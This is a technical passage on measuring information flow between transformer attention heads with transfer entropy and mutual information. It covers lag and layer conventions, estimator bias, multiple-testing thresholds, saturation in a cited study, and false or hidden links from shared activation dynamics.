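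In the natural-language models, part of the correlation did not depend on token order. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the positions within each text, a constant level of correlation remained, which reflected the text's average activation and grew with depth. After they subtracted each text's average, the total correlation no longer rose steadily with depth and was roughly flat in the second half of the network.

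These results come from the residual stream, but heads read from that stream, so the same problems may affect maps of heads. A single past value of B may not be enough, particularly if B is in a deep layer. Pooling many texts without subtracting each text's average may also make a difference between texts look like a dependence over time.

Activations also change systematically along a text. *Priors in Time* (2025) finds that they correlate strongly with recent context and that their statistics are not constant. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the entropy of a layer's activations rises with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off, which happens later in deeper layers. Every text therefore starts with a trend that many heads may share.

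A fixed lag suits transformers less well than oscillators, where an influence takes a typical time to build up. An attention head can fetch a name from the previous token or from 500 tokens back, depending on where the name last occurred. If that distance varies, transfer entropy at a lag of one token will miss most of the link.

### Counting time in layers

The alternative is to treat depth as time, so that each step goes from one layer to the next. Fernando and Guitchounts do this for the residual stream, which suits it well because each coordinate has a value at all 64 recording points and therefore has a past. One token in one text gives only one such sequence, so the repeated observations have to come from many texts. They used the last token of each of 1,000 texts, which were between 100 and 500 characters long. These tokens are at different positions, which can create a relation between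 any two components that change with position. Using the same position in every text would prevent this.

Heads do not fit the scheme. A head in layer 20 computes something at layer 20 and nothing at layer 19, so it has no past of its own. This is a problem for Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy*, an unsigned page in an online guide to judging claims about the inner workings of neural networks. It defines transfer entropy from component A at layer ℓ to component B at layer ℓ+k as

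$$T_{A\to B} = H(B_{\ell+k}\mid B_{\ell+k-1}) - H(B_{\ell+k}\mid B_{\ell+k-1},\,A_\ell)$$

and calls the conditioning term the target's "own earlier state". For a coordinate of the stream, that is clear. For a head, the researcher has to put something else there:

- The head with the same number in the layer below. The numbering is arbitrary, because swapping two heads in a layer along with their matrices leaves the model's computation unchanged.
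- All the residual streams that enter B's layer, up to B's position. These determine B's output completely, so the transfer entropy is zero for every possible sender, including the real ones.
- The residual stream that enters A's layer at the same position. The question then becomes what A's output adds about B beyond what the stream already held. This is the most useful of the three, but other heads in A's layer may have fetched the same material, and the statistic cannot tell which of them B used.

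Within a run, every activation is a function of the tokens, so once we condition on the whole text, no component provides further information about any other. A conditional measure can be positive only if the conditioning leaves out some information about the text, and what it leaves out determines the result.

The guide also treats a high value from A to B with a low value from B to A as genuine flow. But if A is in layer 5 and B in layer 20, the formula gives no value from B to A to compare, since the target must be in the higher layer. The guide attributes zero transfer entropy with high mutual information to a common cause, but in Lizier and Prokopenko's cellular automaton, cells in a repeating pattern had almost no transfer entropy between them and still affected each other. Mechanistic Validity does warn elsewhere that a single high score does not validate a claim. Its page on transfer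 entropy also lists a script that perturbs one component and measures the change downstream, which would give better evidence than the formula.

### Does each layer nearly suffice to predict the next?

For whole layers there is an obvious substitute for a past, which is the layer below. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, build on this idea. They assume that once one knows the state h of layer ℓ+1, layer ℓ adds almost nothing about layer ℓ+2:

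$$I\left(h^{(\ell)};\,h^{(\ell+2)}\mid h^{(\ell+1)}\right)\approx 0$$

They call this near-Markov information flow, after Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The assumption holds exactly for the complete residual streams at all positions, because a layer has no other input. Zhang and colleagues instead average over all tokens, which discards information, so the assumption could fail and needs a test.

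They could not estimate the mutual information directly, so they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two sets of activations from 0 to 1. Their test compares the CKA between layers ℓ and ℓ+2 with the product of the CKAs for the two adjacent pairs, ℓ to ℓ+1 and ℓ+1 to ℓ+2. A model passes if the average difference is below 0.03. All eight Llama and Qwen models passed, with average differences from 0.002 to 0.025.

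This is weak evidence. CKA behaves like the cosine of an angle, which limits how far the score for layers ℓ and ℓ+2 can be from the product:

$$\left|C_{\ell,\ell+2}-C_{\ell,\ell+1}C_{\ell+1,\ell+2}\right|\le\sqrt{(1-C_{\ell,\ell+1}^2)(1-C_{\ell+1,\ell+2}^2)}$$

If neighbouring layers all have a CKA of at least 0.985, the right-hand side is below 0.03 and the model passes automatically. A model can also fail the test when the assumption is true. Suppose the middle layer holds two unrelated numbers with equal variance, the layer below holds only the first, and the layer above holds only the second. The middle layer then determines the upper one completely, but the difference is 0.5.

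Even if the assumption is correct, we can learn little from it about routing between heads. A head in layer 20 can directly read what a head in layer 5 wrote, because the layers between them add to the residual stream without deleting what is already there. In a map of layers, conditioning on layer 19 would remove this link, because the stream at layer 19 also contains what the layer 5 head wrote. A missing arrow from layer 5 to layer 20 is therefore not evidence against a direct link between heads in those layers.

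### Which links the wiring allows

The architecture rules out some arrows, whichever signal is chosen. Suppose head A is in layer a and acts at token position s, and head B is in layer b and acts at position t. Only layers above a can read what A writes, and attention never moves information to an earlier position. On a fixed text, A can therefore affect B only if b > a and t ≥ s.

slavachalnev (2023) draws this as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Influence reaches each state from the lower left and spreads from it to the upper right.

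When the model generates text, information can also flow through the token it emits after position s. That token enters the bottom layer at position s+1 and can affect every layer from there.

| B's layer compared with A's | Same token | Later token, fixed text | Later token, model generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (positive lag in layers) | Yes, through the residual stream | Yes, through attention | Yes, through attention or the emitted token |
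| Same (lag of zero layers) | No | No | Only through the emitted token |
| Lower (negative lag in layers) | No | No | Only through the emitted token |

If A acts on a prompt that a user wrote, its influence can first reach lower layers through the first token the model generates, even if that token comes much later. The rule differs slightly for experts, because in most transformers a layer's heads add their output before its feedforward block reads its input. A head can therefore affect an expert in its own layer at the same token.

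The downward route carries little information. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) puts the limit at about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000, since log₂ 100,000 is 16.6. The actual amount is often much smaller, because a nearly certain token carries almost no information. If a change to A does not change which token the program picks, it has no effect through this route.

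There are still far too many permitted links to identify the real ones. *InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists the input positions whose information is still available at each token and layer. If each head takes information only from the position with its highest attention weight, a layer with 32 heads gives a token access to at most 33 positions, including its own. After two layers the limit is 33 × 33, or 1,089.

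The table also shows that the usual transfer entropy formula omits the most direct route, from A to a B in a higher layer at the same token, because it compares A at one token with B at the next. In ordinary time series, the direction of a link at lag zero can't be identified, but in a transformer the order of the layers determines it. A map of heads that measures time in tokens should therefore include lag zero for pairs in which B is in a higher layer than A.

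Lower layers pose the opposite problem, because arrows can appear where no link is possible. Training makes the top layers carry information about the next token, and that token largely determines what the bottom layers do one step later. Transfer entropy from a top layer to a bottom layer can therefore be substantial even on text that a person wrote, where nothing can travel that way. A test that counts such arrows as errors needs text that the model did not write, because replaying the model's own text reproduces the activations from generation, apart from rounding, and these still reflect the model's choices of tokens.

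Some architectures are designed to break this rule. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) built a transformer whose lowest layer can draw on the highest-level results from earlier tokens. Tirosh and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters that pass back the probabilities of up to 1,024 candidate tokens along with the chosen one. In either design, a head can affect the same layer or a lower one at a later token without going through the emitted token, so arrows that would be impossible in an ordinary transformer may be real.

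## Estimating the measures from recorded activations

The formulas for delayed mutual information and transfer entropy use unknown probabilities, so a researcher needs an estimator, a rule for calculating an approximate value from a finite recording. Most estimators give a positive score even to two unrelated heads, and on a short text the score can be large. Transformers add a difficulty that brain recordings rarely have. A forward pass, which is one run of the model on a text, involves no randomness, so the true transfer entropy can be infinite.

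### The Gaussian formula

The cheapest estimator treats the signals as Gaussian, so that transfer entropy is half the Granger measure. With one number per token for each head, let S_0 be the sum of squared errors in predicting y_{t+1} from y_t alone, and S_1 the sum after adding x_t. The estimate is

$$\hat T_{A\to B} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{S_0}{S_1}$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). An extra predictor cannot make a regression fit its own data worse, so the estimate is never negative. Even a column of random numbers will lower the errors slightly.

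*Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (Barnett and Bossomaier, 2012) derives the size of this chance effect. If the true transfer entropy is zero and the recording has N transitions from one token to the next, then 2N times the estimate follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. The degrees of freedom are the number of extra parameters in the larger regression. Here there is one, the coefficient on x_t. A chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom averages 1, so the estimate averages 1/(2N). For 100 tokens that is about 0.005 nats.

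The estimate is much worse for very short texts. With five time steps, the minimum in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, it averages one bit even if head A's output is Gaussian noise.

The formula detects only linear dependence. If B's next output is large whenever A's is far from zero in either direction, the best straight line through the data may be flat, and the estimate will then be close to zero even if the relationship is exact. The regression also uses the same coefficients at every token. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, describes the transformer as a nonlinear autoregression that varies over time, which seems right, since the attention weights differ at every token. If A raises B's output on half the tokens and lowers it on the other half, the fitted coefficient will be near zero.

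Barnett and Bossomaier's theorem covers other models, as long as the model can represent the true relationship with a fixed number of parameters, so a researcher could fit a more suitable model to a head that is inactive on most tokens. But the theorem also requires the statistics to stay the same throughout the recording, and they usually change over a text. Keeping whole vectors also inflates the estimate. Two heads with 128 dimensions each need 128 × 128 = 16,384 extra coefficients, and with 10,000 tokens the estimate for an unrelated pair would average about 0.8 nats.

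### A million pairs

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads and 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 ordered pairs of heads. Suppose a researcher records activations on 100 tokens and tests every pair with the Gaussian formula. A pair passes the usual 5% test if its estimate is above 0.019 nats. Even if all the heads were independent, about 52,000 pairs would pass.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. To be significant, a pair must then have a p-value below 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a chi-squared value of 29.8 and an estimate of about 0.15 nats. This threshold is thirty times the chance average, but a much lower one would usually produce false positives, because the largest of a million chance estimates is typically around 0.12 nats.

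To reach 0.15 nats, A has to remove about 26% of the error variance that remains after predicting B from its own past. When a head receives input from dozens of others, a single one will rarely remove that much. Barnett and Bossomaier also give the approximate distribution of the estimate when a link is real, which can be used to calculate how often the test would detect the link. With 100 tokens, a link with a true transfer entropy of 0.05 nats, which removes about 10% of the error variance, would pass the test about 1% of the time.

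Leaving out the pairs that the architecture rules out halves the number of tests but lowers the threshold only from 0.149 to 0.142 nats. Using more text lowers it much further, because the threshold is inversely proportional to N. With 10,000 tokens it is 0.0015 nats, and the test would almost always detect the same 0.05-nat link.

Conditional transfer entropy follows the same chi-squared law but needs even more text, because every head in the conditioning set adds a coefficient to both regressions. 100 tokens are too few to condition on the other 1,022 heads, because a regression with more coefficients than observations fits perfectly.

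### Tokens that repeat each other

The calculation so far ignores autocorrelation, the resemblance between neighbouring activations. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) shows that autocorrelation biases the usual tests of mutual information and Granger causality, so too many unrelated pairs appear significant. The paper corrects the tests with Bartlett's formula, which gives the variance of the correlation between two autocorrelated signals.

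In the simplest case, each signal's correlation with its own past shrinks by a constant factor per token, a for one signal and b for the other. If the two signals are unrelated, the variance of their measured correlation is then (1 + ab)/(1 − ab) times what it would be for independent observations. When both factors are 0.9, the variance is about 9.5 times as large, so 100 tokens estimate the correlation about as precisely as 10 or 11 independent ones.

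Transfer entropy is less affected, because conditioning on enough of B's past removes B's autocorrelation. But if the researcher includes too little of that past, the regression errors might still have an autocorrelation factor of 0.5. If A's signal has a factor of 0.9, the variance is then 2.6 times what the test assumes. At the threshold of 0.15 nats, a map of unrelated heads would contain roughly 800 arrows, although the Bonferroni correction was meant to make even one unlikely. The correct threshold would be about 0.39 nats.

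One way around this is to take a single transition from each of many texts, always at the same token position. Ten thousand unrelated texts give 10,000 independent observations, and running a model on that many short texts takes little compute. This sampling does not remove any signal that all the heads follow within a text.

### Bins, history and lag

Binning makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship. The researcher divides each signal's range into bins, counts how often each combination occurs, and puts the observed frequencies into the definition of transfer entropy. This is the plug-in estimator. For a bins on B, b bins on A and k past values of each, Barnett and Bossomaier give the degrees of freedom as

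$$(a-1)\,a^k\,(b^k-1)$$

The table compares the estimators for 10,000 tokens, one past value of each head and all 1,047,552 pairs.

| Estimator | Degrees of freedom | Average score by chance (nats) | Bonferroni threshold (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0015 |
| Two bins per head | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0017 |
| Eight bins per head | 392 | 0.020 | 0.028 |

Eight bins are far too many for 100 tokens. B's next value, B's present value and A's present value have 512 possible combinations, most of which never occur, so the chi-squared law no longer applies. Two unrelated heads would score about 1.1 nats out of a possible ln 8, or 2.08. Using two bins avoids this but records only whether a signal is high or low.

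A longer history also increases the degrees of freedom. With eight bins, using two past values instead of one raises them from 392 to 28,224. Yet for some signals no fixed history is long enough. *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (Santana and Ferreira, 2026) gives the example of a string of zeros and ones in which the chance of a 1 depends on when the last 1 occurred, however far back that was. The chance is 2/5 if the last 1 came an odd number of steps ago and 1/3 if it came an even number of steps ago.

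The plug-in estimate still provably converges to the true value for a class of such signals, provided the history lengthens slowly as the recording grows. The estimator counts blocks made up of the present value and past values, and the block length must stay below the logarithm of the number of tokens divided by the logarithm of the number of joint states. Two heads with two bins each have four joint states, which allows blocks of six tokens in a recording of 10,000 and three in a recording of 100. With eight bins each, they have 64 joint states, and the limits fall to two tokens in the longer recording and one in the shorter, which leaves no room for past values.

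These figures are only a rough guide, since the theorem concerns large samples. The theorem also requires dependence on the past to fade exponentially, so a researcher would first have to remove the constant level of correlation that Cagnetta and Acevedo found within texts.

For regressions, Barnett and Bossomaier recommend choosing the history length with a standard criterion such as the Bayesian information criterion, which balances better fit against a penalty for each parameter. At 100 tokens the penalty is 2.3 nats per parameter, so another past value of B is worth including only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than that, or 0.023 nats per token. It makes sense to choose B's history length before adding A, because too short a history of B inflates the score for A.

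Choosing the lag requires similar care. A researcher who tries 20 lags for each pair and keeps the best has run 20 times as many tests. The threshold needs to account for these extra tests, which raises it modestly, from 0.15 to 0.18 nats for 100 tokens.

### Nearest neighbours and neural networks

Nearest-neighbour estimators use distances that adapt to the data instead of fixed bins. Each transition becomes a point with three coordinates: B's next value, B's present value and A's present value. The program measures the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 4. It then counts the other points within that distance in three smaller sets of coordinates: B's present value alone (n_y), B's present and next values (n_{y′y}), and the present values of both heads (n_{yx}). The estimate is

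$$\hat T_{A\to B} = \psi(k) + \big\langle \psi(n_y+1) - \psi(n_{y'y}+1) - \psi(n_{yx}+1)\big\rangle$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm, and the angle brackets are an average over all points. Small neighbourhoods make the estimate noisy, and large ones blur the relationship.

Finding a threshold is the harder problem for a map of heads. Barnett and Bossomaier left open whether nearest-neighbour estimates follow a useful chi-squared distribution. The alternative is to compare the estimate with estimates from surrogate data, which are recordings altered to destroy the link under test. But with M surrogates the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so reaching 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ would take about 21 million surrogates for every pair.

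Neural estimators are the newest option. Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter (2024), in *TREET*, train small transformers to estimate transfer entropy between continuous signals. They start from a formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sup_f\left\{\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{f}\right]\right\}$$

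The function f has to give high values to samples from P and low values to samples from Q. In TREET, one network learns to use B's past to distinguish B's real next value from a random substitute. A second network learns the same task using both B's past and A's signal. Each network estimates a divergence, and the transfer entropy is the second estimate minus the first.

Luxembourg and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the signals are stationary and a long enough recording is representative of them. With limited training, the subtraction is unreliable. Apart from sampling error, an imperfect f can only underestimate a divergence, so each term is a lower bound, but the difference between the two terms may be too high or too low. If the network given only B's past is less well trained than the other, the estimate is too high and may produce a false arrow.

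In one test of TREET, a simulated communication channel had noise that depended on a value 100 steps earlier. The estimate of the channel's capacity was off by 26.9% when the networks' input covered 90 steps and by 5.0% when it covered 130. Errors also grew with the dimension of the signals, which is a concern for heads with 128 dimensions. A map of 1,024 heads would need a separate network for every ordered pair, which means more than a million training runs.

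Luxembourg and colleagues also analysed the sleep recording in which Schreiber had found more transfer entropy from heart to breath. They found more from breath to heart at every history length they tried. One possible reason is that their definition includes the sender's present value, which Schreiber's leaves out. In a transformer, if A is in a higher layer than B, A's present output may already depend on B's. Including A's present output could then make B's influence on A look like influence from A to B.

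### A network without noise

All these methods assume that the value being estimated is finite. *The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) studies the case in which B's next value is an exact function of the present values of A and B, y_{t+1} = F(x_t, y_t). The transfer entropy from A to B is zero if y_t alone determines y_{t+1}. It is infinite if even some values of y_t leave a continuous range of possible values for y_{t+1}.

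Suppose that from B's present value we know only that its next value is between 0 and 1. If we then learn A's value exactly, we can determine B's next value to any number of decimal places. Each decimal place adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of information, so the total is infinite.

Their example uses two functions, where "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point:

$$F_1(x,y) = 100(x+y) \bmod 1, \qquad F_2(x,y) = x+y \bmod 1$$

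If we know x and y to two decimal places, we know the result of F_2 to within about 0.02. The same knowledge is useless for F_1, because multiplying by 100 moves the unknown digits to the front. We would therefore like the transfer entropy to be lower for F_1, but it is infinite for both.

A computer working with finite data will still produce a finite estimate, but its size depends on how the researcher made it finite. One common way is to add a little noise. Bian and Bollt calculate that uniform noise of width ε gives a mutual information of exactly ln(1/ε) for every function in a family of simple functions. Noise of width 0.01 gives 4.6 nats, and noise of width 0.001 gives 6.9 nats.

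They propose dividing the range of each variable into equal cells instead. For a function that multiplies a uniformly distributed input by a whole number d and keeps the part after the decimal point, L cells give

$$I = \ln L - \ln d$$

as long as L is larger than d. With 300 cells this is 5.0 nats for d = 2 and 1.1 nats for d = 100. Finer cells would raise both figures by the same amount, so the difference of 3.9 nats reflects the functions and not the cells. For transfer entropy, one holds B's present value fixed, does the same calculation for A and B's next value, and averages over B's present values. With 300 cells, F_1 then gives 1.1 nats. F_2 gives between 5.0 and 5.7 before averaging, depending on how the shift by y lines up with the cells.

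Bian and Bollt conjecture a general formula for functions of one variable that never compress their input. The formula cannot be exact even for these functions, because a shift by half a cell spreads each input cell over two output cells, and the formula omits the resulting loss of ln 2 nats. They also tested the formula on wave-shaped functions that compress some inputs. It gave inaccurate values for slow waves but ranked the functions in the right order.

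The remedy thus lets us compare links, but not say how many bits a link carries. Even the comparisons depend on how we choose cell sizes. If one head's output has ten times the range of another's, switching from cells of equal width to equal numbers of cells can change the heads' relative scores by 2.3 nats.

The theorem does not apply directly to most pairs of heads in a transformer, because it requires that A and B together determine B's next value, and in a model with a thousand heads they don't. Whatever the researcher leaves out of the calculation acts as noise and can keep the transfer entropy finite. This noise comes from the researcher's choices, not from the link itself. Suppose B adds up several independent inputs, one of them from A. As the researcher conditions on more of the other inputs, less of B's value remains unexplained and the transfer entropy from A rises. It becomes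 infinite once A is the only input missing. If the conditioning set also contains a copy of A's signal, the transfer entropy drops to zero.

Strictly speaking, a transformer's true values are finite, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length. Bian and Bollt's infinite case needs a continuous range. Rounding also sets a limit, since a number stored in 16 bits cannot carry more than 11.1 nats. The number of observations in a recording usually sets a much lower one. Almost every text produces different activations, so with fine enough cells every observation has a cell to itself, and the estimate equals the logarithm of the number of observations.

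### A mutual information of 6.215

That appears to have happened in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026). Bouchaffra measured mutual information between heads in the same layer of BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair scored 6.215 nats, and a few scored slightly lower, such as 6.204. Bouchaffra took this uniformity as a sign that the heads are highly redundant.

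The study used 500 examples from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For each example and each head, it recorded the list of positions that received the most attention. (One passage describes the record as a single position, but a 200-token text has only 200 positions, which would limit the entropy to 5.3 nats.) Two different problems will almost never produce the same list. If all 500 lists differ, the plug-in entropy of each head is ln 500, or 6.2146 nats, and so is the joint entropy of any two heads. Their mutual information is then ln 500 + ln 500 − ln 500 = ln 500, regardless of what the heads do.

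The small deviations fit this explanation. If four pairs of problems happened to share a list in one head, that head's entropy would fall to 6.204. Its mutual information with any head whose lists all differ would fall to the same value.

The study's main finding was that every group of three heads had a negative score, which Bouchaffra interpreted as higher-order redundancy. The score for heads A, B and C is the mutual information between A and B when C is known, minus the same quantity when C is not known. If C's list is different for every problem, knowing it identifies the problem, so A and B share no further information. The first term is then zero, and the score cannot be positive.

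In GPT-2's first layer, head 1 had a lower entropy than the others. Pair scores in that layer went as low as about 5.4, and the score for heads 0, 1 and 2 was −5.403. If the entropies of heads 0 and 2 are at the ceiling, the lowest pair score is head 1's own entropy and the three-head score is the negative of that entropy.

Bouchaffra also removed the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 when the same number of heads were removed at random. But when most heads are at the ceiling, the importance score mainly ranks heads by their own entropy. The experiment therefore suggests that removing heads with repetitive attention patterns harms prediction less, but it provides little evidence about redundancy between heads.

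Two quick checks can detect this kind of ceiling. Halving the number of examples lowers a saturated estimate by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Pairing one head's lists with another head's lists from different problems leaves a saturated estimate unchanged, even though the heads no longer share a text.

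## How shared activation dynamics produce false links

Shared activation dynamics change the true value of transfer entropy. More data and a better estimator reduce only estimation error, so even a perfect estimate from an infinitely long recording can show a directed link between two heads that have no effect on each other.

### One signal in two heads

Suppose some property of a text, such as how much it resembles code, varies from token to token. Call it g, and let it have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens. Heads x and y both follow it:

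$$x_t = g_t + u_t, \qquad y_t = g_t + v_t$$

Here u and v stand for everything else in the text that affects each head, and their variances are 0.1 and 1. To keep the calculation simple, let all the variables be Gaussian, and let u and v be independent of g, of each other and from one token to the next.

Predicting either head's next output comes down to estimating the present value of g. If V is the variance that remains in g once we have seen the available outputs, then the error variance of the prediction is

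$$0.81\,V + 0.19 + \text{noise variance of the head}$$

where 0.81 is 0.9² and 0.19 is the new variation that enters g at each token. V is easy to find because the inverses of the variances add up. We start with 1 for g itself, seeing x adds 1/0.1 = 10, and seeing y adds 1.

From y alone, V is 1/2 and the error in predicting y is 1.595. From both heads, V is 1/12 and the error falls to 1.2575. For head x, the error is 0.3636 from x alone and 0.3575 from both. With one past value of each head, the transfer entropies are therefore

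$$T_{x\to y} = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1.595}{1.2575} = 0.119 \text{ nats}, \qquad T_{y\to x} = \tfrac12\ln\frac{0.3636}{0.3575} = 0.009 \text{ nats}$$

The head that follows the shared signal g with less noise appears to be the sender. Head y's past leaves much uncertainty about g, and x's past removes most of it, while y's past adds little to what x's past already reveals. A common cause can therefore produce nonzero transfer entropy, contrary to the assumption in the Mechanistic Validity guide. With 10,000 tokens, the threshold corrected for testing a million pairs of heads was 0.0015 nats, and the transfer entropy in both directions would easily exceed it.

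Longer histories only partly help. If we condition on the receiving head's entire past and then add the other head's entire past, the two values fall to 0.072 and 0.006 nats. Head y's past can never fully determine g, so x's past always adds some information.

Winkler, Panknin and colleagues (2015), in *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality*, describe the same effect in brain recordings, where two noisy sensors that pick up one signal help to predict each other. They also simulated 300 pairs of series, each 2,000 steps long, in which a hidden third series drove both. The usual Granger test found false links in these pairs, and also when each observed series was a mixture of the same two independent signals. Attention heads resemble the second case, since each head reads a mixture of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream.

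With more than two heads, the false arrows form a pattern. Suppose 200 heads follow g with different amounts of noise. All 39,800 ordered pairs among them have positive transfer entropy, and for any two heads the value is larger from the cleaner head to the noisier one. On a map, the cleanest head would therefore look like a hub that sends to the other 199. If the clean heads were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the arrows would point from a higher layer to a lower one, which the architecture rules out, but the other half would look plausible.

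### When the receiver looks like the sender

Measurement noise can also make a real link appear reversed. *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality* (2007) shows this for a simple linear pair in which one series drives the other. Noise in either recording can hide the true link, but only noise in the driver's recording can create a false link from the receiver back to the driver.

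Winkler and colleagues simulated an example. A slowly changing series x drives a second series y through

$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + e_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5\,y_t + e'_t$$

where e and e′ are independent with variance 1. The variance of x is then about 10.3. If the recording of x contains extra noise of variance 9, the transfer entropy with one-step histories is 0.048 nats from x to y and 0.122 nats from y to x. The larger value points the wrong way, because y holds a delayed but cleaner record of x than the recording of x does.

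Researchers can record a transformer's activations exactly, but reducing a head's output to its norm has an effect similar to measurement noise. The norm includes parts of the output that the receiving head never reads, and these act as noise in the recording of the sending head.

A different kind of reversal comes from components that depend little on their own past. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* gives an example with three strongly coupled units, X, Y and Z. X takes its next state almost entirely from Y, which took its own state from X one step earlier. Z also copies from X and Y but sends nothing to either. Transfer entropy from Z to X is still positive, because Z's present state reflects X's state one step ago. That earlier state helps predict X's next state, but a one-step history of X omits it.

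An attention head computes its output afresh at each token from the residual streams, so it carries no state of its own forward. Its last output may be a poor summary of what determines its next one, and any other head whose output happens to be a better summary will look like a source.

### Different delays and a shared trend

In the first example, g reached both heads at the same token. If it reaches one of them earlier, the false link can grow, shrink or change direction. The table gives the transfer entropies in nats for several versions of the example. Every row except the second uses one past value of each head.

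| Version | From x to y | From y to x |
|---|---|---|
| g reaches both heads at the same token | 0.119 | 0.009 |
| The same, with the entire past of both heads | 0.072 | 0.006 |
| The same, but both heads have a noise variance of 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| g reaches x one token before y | 0.192 | 0.006 |
| g reaches y one token before x | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| g is a steady trend along the text | 0.163 | 0.020 |

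In the fifth row, the noisier head receives the signal earlier, and this lead almost exactly offsets the effect of its noise. The map would show balanced flow in both directions, even though the two heads exchange no information.

Delays matter even more if g has no memory, so that its value at one token doesn't help predict its value at the next. If g reaches both heads at the same token, one-step transfer entropy is zero in both directions. If it reaches x one token before y, the transfer entropy is 0.303 nats from x to y and zero from y to x. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019) reports the same contrast in simulations. The test statistic behaved as it should without a link when common inputs arrived simultaneously, but common inputs with different delays produced a false direction.

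A link can be false even when its measured delay is sharp and plausible. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes how to measure the delay of a real influence by calculating transfer entropy at many lags and picking the lag with the highest value. When one of two series drives the other, this provably recovers the true delay. But if g reaches y five tokens after it reaches x, transfer entropy will be highest at a lag of five tokens, even though nothing travelled from x to y. Such delays arise easily in a transformer, because one head may respond to a word as soon as it appears, while another may respond only to what a third head has copied forward from an earlier token.

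The last row of the table shows collective activation drift. Suppose the activity of both heads rises steadily from the start of a text to the end, and the noise is as before. This shared trend has a variance of 1 over the whole text but barely changes from one token to the next, so its correlation between neighbouring tokens is almost 1. The false link from x to y is then 0.163 nats, larger than in the original example.

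Many researchers first standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This leaves the result at exactly 0.163 nats, because the Gaussian estimate depends only on the ratio of two error variances, and rescaling y multiplies both by the same number. Standardising also leaves the shape of a trend unchanged. Using 20 past values of each head would lower the result to about 0.02 nats, because y's own past would then give a better estimate of the trend, but that is still far above the threshold for 10,000 tokens.

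*Causality detection and turbulence in fusion plasmas* (2013) lists a stationary state, in which the statistics do not change over time, as a requirement for using transfer entropy. It also warns that an undetected third variable may act on two measured ones with different delays, and advises relying on physical insight to judge whether the measurements include every relevant variable. *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (2026) notes that causal estimates from brain recordings may vary a good deal between time windows and depend on the choice of lag.

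### When synchrony hides a real link

Shared dynamics can also remove arrows that ought to be there. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* gives an extreme case with two chaotic units, where x drives y and y has no effect on x:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,f(y_t) + \varepsilon\, f(x_t), \qquad f(z) = 4z(1-z)$$

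When the coupling strength ε is below 0.5, the units move differently, and transfer entropy is positive from x to y and zero from y to x, which correctly reflects the one-way coupling from x to y. Above 0.5, the units synchronise and follow identical paths, so transfer entropy drops to zero in both directions while mutual information reaches its maximum. With coupling in both directions, the same happens for ε between 0.25 and 0.75. Transfer entropy also fails at a few other settings of the two-way version, where the units settle into a repeating pattern.

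The units are still coupled. If ε = 0.6 and both units are at 0.2, both will move to 0.64. If someone sets x to 0.5 instead, y will move to 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.856. More than half of y's next state comes from x, but as long as the two are equal, y's own past predicts that state as well as x's past does. The repeating pattern in Lizier and Prokopenko's cellular automaton hid real effects for the same reason.

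Perfect synchrony is rare, but partial correlation has the same effect to a lesser degree. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, derive how much of a real link remains visible. They take a linear system in which a source drives a receiver, and let F be the variance of the receiver's response to the source, divided by the variance of the receiver's noise. If ρ is the correlation between source and receiver at the same moment, then

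$$T = \tfrac12 \ln\left[1 + F\,(1-\rho^2)\right]$$

Suppose F is 1, so that the response is as large as the noise. Transfer entropy is 0.347 nats if the source and receiver are uncorrelated, 0.087 nats if their correlation is 0.9, and 0.010 nats if it is 0.99. The influence is equally strong in all three cases, but transfer entropy leaves out the part of the source's effect that the receiver's present state already predicts.

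Conditioning on more components can only increase the loss. In brain scans of 10 people, with each brain divided into 80 regions, Cattafesta and colleagues found that the Granger measure fell 39.4% short of the calculated response when they conditioned on the receiver alone, and 73.0% short when they also conditioned on all the other regions. Both quantities come from the same fitted linear model, and nobody intervened on the brains, so the percentages show how much the choice of measure matters but not how strong the real connections are.

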